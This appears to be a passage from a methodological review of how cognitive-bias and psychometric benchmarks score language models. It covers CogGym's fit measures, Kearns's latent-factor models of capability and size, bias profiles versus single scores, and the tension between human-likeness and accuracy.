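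A model whose effects were all twice as large as people's would still have an R² of 1. So would a model that exactly reversed the human pattern, because squaring a correlation removes its sign. Wu and colleagues have another measure that compares the full spread of answers and would detect both problems. But repeated replies from one model varied so little that, for this measure, they asked the models to state what percentage would choose each option. Doing this well shows that a model can describe a range of answers, but is not evidence about its own choices. CogGym also has no experiments in which a participant's answers affect what comes next.

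### Separating size, capability and error

Larger models matched people better in CogGym. Among the freely downloadable models, the correlation between size and R² was 0.81 for text experiments. After Wu and colleagues accounted for size, newer models were detectably closer to people only on video, not on text or images. A difference between two models' scores may therefore reflect a difference in size that affects nearly every test.

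Kearns's thesis tries to separate the two. It starts from the *latent factor model*, which explains scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities. Kearns applied it to 4,395 freely downloadable models, all now old, on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions with right answers. The tasks included detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and it was moderately related to model size. Kearns suspected that the supposed ability largely reflected the number of parameters.

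The *structured capabilities model* adds size as an influence on each capability:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = λ × capability + measurement error

The full model also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, starting at the level of random guessing and flattening out near 100%. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so no single factor dominated. The size term may have contributed little to this result, because a version with the curve but without size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size did improve the measures of fit that penalize complexity. The full model also predicted the best models' scores on a new task better than the main earlier method did, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47, but this difference was not statistically significant.

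Doing the same for conformity or risk-taking would be useful but would require changes to the method. The S-shaped curve assumes that scores rarely fall below chance. Chance is 50% on a two-option conformity item, so Kearns's formula gives no valid value for a model that conforms 40% of the time. Setting the lower limit to zero easily fixes this. A harder problem is that a tendency may not consistently rise or fall with model size. Llama 3.1 8B conformed more than the 70B version on reasoning problems but less when voting on fruit. Many companies also keep their models' sizes secret.

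The main obstacle to applying Kearns's statistical model to psychological tests is the number of AI models available. With 19 tests and five capabilities, the statistical model has to estimate 129 quantities, which is hopeless with 50 AI models. A habit that affects every test, such as agreeing with whatever the item states, would also look like a shared psychological trait. Researchers could measure that habit separately and include it in the statistical model as another influence, alongside AI model size. It makes sense to separate design, tendency and error in psychological tests too, but nobody has shown that Kearns's statistical model works for them.

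### One score or a profile

A single "bias score" makes models easy to rank, but opposite effects can cancel out in it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the models showed anchoring in the human direction and framing in the reverse direction, so an average of the two would describe neither. Bose dropped a planned summary score for a similar reason.

Rankings can also depend on which biases a test includes. *CogBias* (2026) measured four families of bias in three models and found that the models' ranking varied by family. A prompt meant to reduce bias made the models' choices much less dependent on the position of the options but slightly lowered their accuracy on judgement tasks. A combined score could have shown this as an overall improvement.

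Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue for supplementing benchmark rankings with profiles, which might show that one model is more accurate than another but also easier to sway. Their argument is conceptual, but it fits the evidence from the bias studies. Someone choosing a model to review other agents' work needs to know whether it gives in when the majority is wrong, and its average score across anchoring, framing and sunk-cost tests helps little with that.

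Comparing two models' profiles entry by entry increases the risk of finding a false difference. If two identical models take 20 independent tests, and a researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false difference on each, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Each entry is also based on less data than the average. In CogArena, the same model often showed no human pattern in one session and some in the next. Changing the answer format can also reverse a ranking. A profile is therefore worth reporting only if each entry has its own margin of error, covering variation across wordings, items and runs, and if the researchers chose the entries before seeing the results. An average is still reasonable when its parts measure closely related things, or when the research question is about an average, as in CogGym.

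### Human-like or good at the task

A ranking also depends on whether a high score means performing well or responding as people do. Suppose a light appears at random, on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, and a participant guesses the side each time. Always guessing left is correct 70% of the time. Many people instead use *probability matching*, guessing left about 70% of the time and right about 30%, which is correct only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports that every model tested chose the best strategy on a task of this kind, compared with 30% of people, so the models performed well but imitated people badly.

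Accuracy and similarity to people do not always conflict. Wu and colleagues found accuracy figures for 11 of their experiments, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to resemble people more in those where its accuracy was higher relative to human accuracy. But Wu and colleagues deliberately chose experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible, so a model that made more mistakes would usually also be less human-like. In tasks designed to expose human errors, a more accurate model can easily look less human.

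What a score difference means also depends on the kind of question. *Behavioral Economics of AI* reports that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. If a benchmark combined both kinds of task into one human-likeness score, better reasoning could cancel out a real change in the models' preferences.

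Researchers who want models to stand in for survey respondents should score how closely the models' answers match people's, including the mistakes people make. A company that wants help with investment decisions should score the quality of the decisions. Some questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no answer key. On these, agreement with the average participant shows only that the model's judgement is common among the people tested.

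Some benchmarks can keep the two standards apart by testing both. Three of the 24 tasks in *CogJev* (2026), including a card-sorting test, have one mode in which the model predicts a person's choices and another in which it makes its own. On a probability-matching task set up this way, a model could correctly predict that a person will sometimes choose the right-hand option, yet choose the left-hand option every time itself.
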